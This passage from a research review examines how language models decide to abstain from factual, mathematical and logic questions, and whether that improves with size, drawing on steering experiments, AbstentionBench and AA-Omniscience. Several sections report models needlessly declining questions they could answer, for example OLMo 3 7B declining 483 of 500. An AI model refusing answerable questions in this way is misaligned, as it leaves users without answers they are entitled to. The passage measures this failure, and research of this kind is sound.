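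Steering was much less effective on factual questions, where the model had to say whether a passage contained the answer. It made the models object to answerable questions 4 to 24 percentage points more often than a random direction did. The reverse test was impossible because the unsteered models almost never objected to unanswerable questions (only seven replies qualified across all four models). These questions still don't ask about unfamiliar names, but they are closer to ordinary factual questions than questions about dividing by zero are.

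### Base models detect impossibility too

Du and Hu repeated the detection test on six base models from 7 to 70 billion parameters and got a mean AUC of 0.977 on mathematics. Qwen3-8B scored 0.983 before post-training and 0.992 after it, while Qwen3-14B scored 0.989 before and 0.988 after. These models can evidently recognise impossible questions before post-training.

The angle with the safety-refusal direction also changed little. Across six pairs of base and chat models, the cosine rose by 0.037 on average and by at most 0.110, in Qwen3-8B. It hardly changed in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, although the base model refused harmful requests too rarely for Du and Hu to confirm that its refusal direction worked. They could not compute the more relevant behaviour direction for base models, because it requires a model that follows instructions. Post-training could therefore still connect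 recognition to objecting, even though it doesn't create the recognition.

### Confidence as a cause of abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of a threshold directly in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave models 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on separate questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. They warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

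In all four models analysed, lower confidence when the model had to choose an answer predicted abstention once abstaining was allowed. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of either question difficulty or how easily a search could find relevant text. The indifference point is the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and abstain.

| Model | Right when it had to choose | Abstained when allowed | Indifference point |
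|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | about 77% |

The GPT-4o figure is less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on what else the statistical model includes besides confidence. With confidence as the only predictor, the coefficients that Kumaran and colleagues report imply an indifference point of about 56%.

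Among the three open models in the table, the larger ones are more cautious, but a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, doesn't fit this pattern. It abstained on only 4% of questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. The models also differ in developer and training, and Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The results therefore show that models can have very different thresholds, but not that larger models have higher ones.

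The models' abstentions followed their confidence but were still inaccurate. When allowed to abstain, GPT-4o gave 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones than when forced to choose. About 40% of the answers it withheld would therefore have been wrong, compared with about 36% if it had abstained at random. The figures are 50% and 45% for Gemma, 41% and 34% for Qwen, and 34% and 32% for DeepSeek. The misleading warning probably made the models abstain too much, but they were also poor at choosing which questions to drop.

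To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B along the difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, all of which it had answered correctly. The model abstained about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The added vector was at most 6% of the residual stream's length, so this steering was far weaker than what Ferrando and colleagues used in Gemma 2 2B. This is good evidence that a fairly small internal change can control abstention.

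It is less clear that the change is in confidence alone. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Their direction therefore includes the model's tendency to abstain, so moving along it should change abstention even if confidence in the answer plays no part. Their statistical analysis attributes about two thirds of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answers, but that shift also includes the probability of abstaining.

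The signal also differs from familiarity with a name. In Gemma 3 27B, probes could read confidence from the residual stream just before the answer, but not at the end of the question, before the options appeared. The signal therefore seems to come from comparing the options. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 70B abstained far less often than the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B did on PopQA, where the model had to supply the answer itself. Having options may make a model more likely to pick an answer, so abstention rates from the two formats aren't comparable.

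In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. At 80% confidence, a model that followed this instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold reached 80%. DeepSeek switched at about 76%, Qwen at 67%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at 46%. Gemma needed different wording. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. Using only the original prompt would have made Gemma, the smallest model, look unable to act on its confidence.

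## Whether abstention becomes better calibrated with size

A larger model can usually answer more questions correctly, so it can give fewer wrong answers without becoming any better at declining to answer the rest. To find out whether abstention itself improves, researchers have to separate which questions a model can answer from how it responds to those it can't. Several common measures combine the two, which explains some of the disagreement about the effect of size.

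### How to measure abstention

Suppose a small model and a large one answer the same 100 questions.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Declined | 50 | 5 |
| Accuracy on the questions it answers | 60% | 84% |
| Guess share | 29% | 75% |

The guess share is the proportion of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declining, out of all those it fails to get right. It is 20 out of 70 for the small model and 15 out of 20 for the large one. The large model makes fewer errors and its answers are more reliable, but by this measure it abstains worse, because it usually guesses when it lacks the answer, while the small model usually declines.

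*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) calls the guess share the "hallucination rate" and also counts partly correct answers as failures. The name is easy to misread as the share of all replies that are wrong. The large model's hallucination rate is 75%, but only 15 of its 100 replies are wrong.

The guess share can't detect needless abstentions, meaning questions that the model declined but would have got right. To find those, researchers have to make the model answer anyway. Let B be the number of declined questions it would have got right, D the number of declined questions it would have got wrong, and C the number of wrong answers it actually gave. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) uses these two measures:

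abstention precision = D / (B + D)

abstention recall = D / (C + D)

Precision is the share of abstentions that were justified, and recall is the share of questions beyond the model's knowledge that it declined. Suppose the small model would have correctly answered 10 of the 50 questions it declined, and the large model 1 of 5. Precision is then 80% for both, but recall is 67% for the small model (40 of 60) and 21% for the large one (4 of 19). A model that declines everything has perfect recall and a guess share of zero, so neither recall nor guess share is very informative on its own.

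Some benchmarks use questions that nobody could answer, so there is no need to force the model to answer. On these benchmarks, recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and precision is the share of its abstentions that are on unanswerable questions.

A scoring rule can combine knowledge and abstention in one number. Each right answer earns 1 point, each abstention earns 0, and each wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect this many points from answering:

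p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering with confidence p has a positive expected score only if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering at 80% confidence gains 0.2 points on average (0.8 − 0.6), and answering at 70% loses 0.2 (0.7 − 0.9). If wrong answers lose no points, t is zero, and any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score.

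With t at 75%, the small model in the example scores −30 and the large one +35. No penalty would put the small model ahead, because it has fewer right answers and more wrong ones. A model can therefore get a better total score just by knowing more.

Calibration error applies to models that give a confidence level with each answer. Researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. For example, a model might give 60 answers at 90% confidence and get 45 right (75%), and give 40 answers at 60% confidence and get 24 right (60%). Its calibration error would be 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

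A model with a low calibration error can still be bad at choosing what to decline. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained the open model OLMo 3 7B to state its confidence more accurately, and two of the three resulting versions gave a confidence of 29% for about 99% of their answers. Their average confidence was closer to their accuracy than before, but their stated confidence varied too little to show which answers to withhold.

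### Gains within model families

The best-known evidence that confidence becomes better calibrated with size, from Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, comes mostly from base models. They also found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until they adjusted its temperature, a single number that makes all of its probabilities more or less extreme. Later work has looked at how post-training affects a model's confidence.

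Moon found much the same in four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, raised their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 points on average but hardly changed their accuracy. After a temperature adjustment, calibration error was within 1.5 points of its level before that training. Post-training seems to exaggerate these models' confidence without destroying the information in it. But Moon compared stages of training rather than model sizes, so it remains unclear whether the 2022 trend with size holds in current chat models.

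Some of the best figures comparing abstention across sizes of the same model family come from a benchmark for robots. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that process images as well as text, on 1,636 answerable and 1,636 unanswerable questions about video frames from inside buildings. An unanswerable question might ask what is on the white cabinet when there are several white cabinets, or whether the floor is wet in a room the camera never entered.

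| Qwen3-VL Instruct | Unanswerable questions declined (recall) | Abstentions that were justified (precision) | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 23.6% | 66.6% | 11.9% |
| 4B | 27.9% | 80.7% | 6.7% |
| 8B | 33.9% | 82.0% | 7.5% |
| 32B | 31.3% | 87.5% | 4.5% |

(The last column follows from the other two, because the benchmark has equal numbers of both kinds of question.)

Wu and colleagues conclude that scaling improves abstention within a family. Precision rises with each increase in model size, but recall rises by about 10 points up to 8 billion parameters and then falls slightly. The largest model still answers more than two thirds of the questions it should decline, while people declined 91% of them. The clearest benefit of size here is fewer wrongly declined questions that the model could have answered.

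Needless abstentions also become rarer with size in the chat versions of Gemma 4. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles whose answer was always either true or false, but added "Unknown" as an option. As size increased from E2B to 31B, the chat models chose "Unknown" less often and the base models chose it more often, until the two rates met at the larger sizes. For the two smallest models on one set of puzzles, each point of accuracy gained from post-training came with 0.8 to 1.5 points more needless abstention. This extra abstention nearly disappeared at the two largest sizes.

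This result supports the idea that small models learn a cruder rule for declining to answer, but solving a logic puzzle from stated facts is very different from recalling where an obscure athlete was born.

On factual questions, the larger OLMo 2 model was better at deciding when to abstain. Moon told models to decline if their chance of being right was below 75%, then scored them with the matching penalty of 3 points per error. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 declined 6% of a sample of questions and scored below zero, the score for always declining. The 32-billion-parameter version declined 36% and scored well above zero. The larger model probably knows more, which accounts for some of the improvement, but we would expect a model that had only gained knowledge to decline less. The next generation doesn't repeat the pattern, since its 7-billion-parameter model declined 70% and its 32-billion-parameter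 model declined 67%.

### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, is the most extensive evidence against an effect of model size. It draws on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out necessary context, are unclear about what the user wants, or concern facts that may have changed since training. The researchers made some of the unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question, which could reduce a word problem to "How many apples remain?"

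A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for missing details or pointed out a problem with the question. Llama 3.1 8B graded the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure was recall, because precision was generally high. Recall ranged across datasets from almost perfect on questions with no known answer to almost zero on medical questions with missing details.

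Averaged over the datasets, Llama 3.1's recall barely changed from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Grading errors could hide a small effect, and averaging could hide opposite trends. Models with higher accuracy abstained better on mathematics problems with missing context but worse on questions whose answers had changed since training. The second trend is plausible because a model that has learned the old answer well would tend to be more confident in it.

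Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were trained from. Reasoning training reduced recall by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Giving one of the models, s1.1 32B, a longer reasoning budget made its answers more accurate but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one dataset. The models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. The researchers suspect that training that rewards correct answers pushes models to commit to an answer.

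The robot benchmark suggests that reasoning may lower recall, the share of unanswerable questions a model declines, more in larger models. At 2 billion parameters, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL had a recall 2 points higher than the ordinary version. At 4, 8 and 32 billion, it was 1, 7 and 10 points lower. The largest reasoning model declined fewer unanswerable questions than the smallest (21.7% against 25.6%), although its abstentions were far more often justified (92% against 75%). Comparing a small ordinary model with a large reasoning model could therefore lead a reader to blame size for an effect of reasoning.

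### Why a little knowledge can make abstention harder

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that abstaining at the right times can be easier for a small model. A model that has learned nothing about a subject can decline every question on it, while one that has learned part of the subject has to judge each question separately.

Suppose a small model can't correctly answer any of 100 questions about a rare language, and a large model can correctly answer 50. The small model can abstain perfectly by declining every question about the language. The large model has to separate the questions it can answer from those it can't, and if it classifies 80% of each group correctly, it gives 10 wrong answers and needlessly declines 10 questions. Its recall for abstention is 80%, compared with 100% for the small model, even though the large model has much more information about which questions it can answer.

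Abstention therefore doesn't have to improve with size. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, provides some evidence on whether small models really take advantage of the easier task. The original version had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and are told that declining is better than being wrong. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an error lowers the score as much as a right answer raises it, which corresponds to t = 50%.

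In the first results, from November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right and had a guess share of 26%. Claude 4.1 Opus, from a larger and more expensive tier of Anthropic's models, got 36% right, and its guess share was 48% according to Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). In 100 questions, Haiku would give about 22 wrong answers and Opus about 31. Opus was still more reliable when it answered, since about 54% of its answers were right, compared with 42% of Haiku's. This looks similar to the worked example, except that the more knowledgeable model also made more errors.

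Artificial Analysis found that larger open models were more accurate but not always more reliable. Llama 3.1 405B had a guess share of 51%, one of the lowest at the time, and scored better overall than larger versions of Kimi K2.

The small open models of 2026 differ more from one another than the large ones do. The table combines figures from three Artificial Analysis pages: *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), a report on MiniCPM5-2B (2026), and the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard as it stood in September. Some counts are calculated from the published scores.

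| Model | Parameters | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Guess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 billion | At most about 6 | At least 89 | At least 89% |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 1 billion | At most about 1 | About 1 | 1% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 1.3 billion | At most about 8 | At least 85 | At least 85% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.6 billion | 8 | 20 | 22% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 16 | 69 | 82% |

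MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest guess share on the leaderboard in September, below every frontier model, because it declined almost every question. The few answers it gave were mostly wrong. Jackson and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, acknowledged that a model that always declined would score zero and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested. They considered this case rare because every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions, but MiniCPM5-1B comes close to it.

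Declining almost every question is sensible for a model that can answer almost none of them correctly, as Kalai and colleagues' argument implies. But it doesn't show that the model can distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, because almost all of these questions are of the second kind. A better test would use easier questions, of which the model would get perhaps a third right.

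MiniCPM5-1B and MiniCPM-V 4.6 are similar in size and come from the same lab, OpenBMB, but MiniCPM5-1B declines nearly everything and MiniCPM-V 4.6 guesses nearly every time, so size can't explain the difference. The guess share rises from 1% in MiniCPM5-1B to 22% in MiniCPM5-2B, though the smaller model ran without reasoning and the larger one with it. Qwen3.5 9B has much more knowledge than Qwen3.5 0.8B but still guesses on about four fifths of the questions beyond its knowledge. This fits the earlier finding that the smaller Qwen3 models hardly ever decline.

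### The strongest models in late 2026

Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. On the new version, the highest-scoring model guesses much less than its nearest rivals. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives scores for all three models below, and some of the other figures are derived from those scores. The guess share for Opus comes from a separate article by the firm.

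| Model | Score | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Guess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | About 59 | About 5 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | About 65 | About 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68 | About 22 | About 69% |

Of the three, Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly and guesses the most. Carbon gets about nine fewer questions right but gives about 17 fewer wrong answers, which puts it ahead overall. Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower guess share, 4%, but its score is outside the top three, so it can't have got more than about half the questions right. The firm put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November.

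These developers don't disclose the sizes of their models, so the figures can't show a trend with parameter count. The figures do show that models with similar knowledge can behave very differently when they lack an answer. They also limit how far the 2025 result on reasoning applies, because Carbon and Argon got their low guess shares at high reasoning effort. Reasoning models can therefore decline to answer when they don't know.

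The guess share can also change quickly between generations from one developer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra. Because accuracy did not drop, this is a real improvement in abstention, but the figures don't show whether model size contributed to it. The share may have since risen to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra, but the questions changed in between.

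### How much depends on the instructions

A trend with model size can reverse when the instructions change slightly. Moon asked models factual questions and told them to abstain if their probability of being right was below 75%. In a second version, Moon added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain".

| Share of questions declined | Threshold only | With the extra line |
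|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17% | 66% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 6% | 94% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36% | 98% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 70% | 97% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 67% | 80% |

The larger Qwen3 model declined more often than the smaller one without the extra line, but less often with it. The apparent effect of size on abstention in Qwen3 therefore depends on the prompt. Across Moon's main set of 12 model versions with 3 to 8 billion parameters, average abstention ranged from 9% to 55% depending on the wording of prompts without the extra line, and reached 91% with it.

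The threshold itself had little effect. When Moon raised it from 50% to 90%, the 12 versions should have declined more questions, or at least no fewer. Instead, abstention fell by 0.8 points with the extra line, where it was already too high to rise much, and by 5.5 points without it. In eight other models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, abstention with the extra line changed by between −0.6 and +4.8 points.

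The strongest models may be better at adjusting how often they abstain to a stated threshold. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues found four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had always abstained. The large models that Kumaran and colleagues tested also adjusted to the threshold, though imperfectly. But those studies used different models and, in Kumaran and colleagues' case, multiple-choice questions, so the contrast can't be attributed to size alone.

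Part of the difficulty may be that a model has to estimate its confidence and apply the rule at the same time. Moon separated the two by telling models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, then asking whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 smaller versions averaged 0.04 and Qwen3-14B reached 0.46. But when Qwen3-14B had to rely on its own confidence, its abstention rate rose by only 3.4 points between the lowest and highest thresholds.

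A model that abstains often can also decline many questions it would have answered correctly. With the extra line and a threshold of 50%, OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions. When it had to answer those 483, it got 32% right, so its abstention precision was about 68%.

The models contained better information about whether their answers were correct than their replies reflected. Moon asked each model in a separate conversation whether its answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the result into a probability. When only answers with a probability of at least 50% were kept, the 12 versions answered 46% of the questions on average, and 71% of those answers were right. With the extra line, they answered only 7%, and 82% of those answers were right. The method worked less well when Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, where it did worse than always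 declining at a threshold of 75%.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found a similar result with Qwen3-14B. When told the threshold, the model answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. They then trained a separate copy to judge which answers to release. With this copy as a filter, the system answered 31% of the questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it did better than simpler filters but worse than declining every time.

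In earlier experiments, Terven and colleagues made a rough comparison of model sizes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B to answer or decline, with penalties for errors, and scored both so that always declining earned zero. The larger model scored +0.034 on TriviaQA and −0.037 on NQ-Open, while the smaller one scored −0.004 on both. The smaller model's scores are so close to zero that it may have learned to decline nearly everything. They warn that the two models also started from different points, so these results can't isolate the effect of size.

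The effect of offering an abstention option also depends on the type of question. In Ling and colleagues' main experiment, on three commercial models, adding "Unknown" as an option cut accuracy by 19.8 points on true-or-false logic puzzles but by only about 1 point on questions with four options. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. When the researchers removed the option and asked the declined puzzles again, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so the models could probably solve about a third of the puzzles they had declined.

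Training on examples of abstention can teach a similar shortcut. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to recognise unanswerable questions about buildings, and its recall rose from 27% to 83%. But the model did just as well when they replaced the images with random ones. It had learned which words tend to appear in unanswerable questions, and a simple text-only classifier performed about as well. A study that compared fine-tuned models of different sizes on a benchmark like this might measure only how well each had learned the wording.

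### Which measures improve with size

| Measure | Where it improves | Where it does not, or is untested |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 | Qwen3 from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on PopQA |
| Abstention precision | Qwen3-VL | Few tests on factual recall |
| Abstention recall | Qwen3-VL Instruct from 2 to 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion; Qwen3-VL reasoning versions |
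| Guess share | No clear case within a family | Higher in the larger MiniCPM5; above 80% in Qwen3.5 at both sizes |
| Calibration error | Anthropic's base models of 2022 | Untested in current chat models |
| Response to a stated threshold | Perhaps in frontier models | Almost none in open models up to 32 billion |

Larger models' greater knowledge probably explains why precision improves more reliably than recall. A model that can solve more questions has fewer occasions to decline needlessly, even if its rule for declining stays the same. Recall and the guess share depend on how the model handles the questions it still can't solve. In the available comparisons, the developer's training and the wording of the prompt affect this more than size does.

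A cleaner test within one family would first force every model to answer, then compare how often each abstains, under several prompts, on the questions they all got wrong. A larger model would then not look worse just because the questions it still fails are the most deceptive ones. The test would also need to count the questions each model declined but could have answered, since otherwise a model like MiniCPM5-1B would score best.
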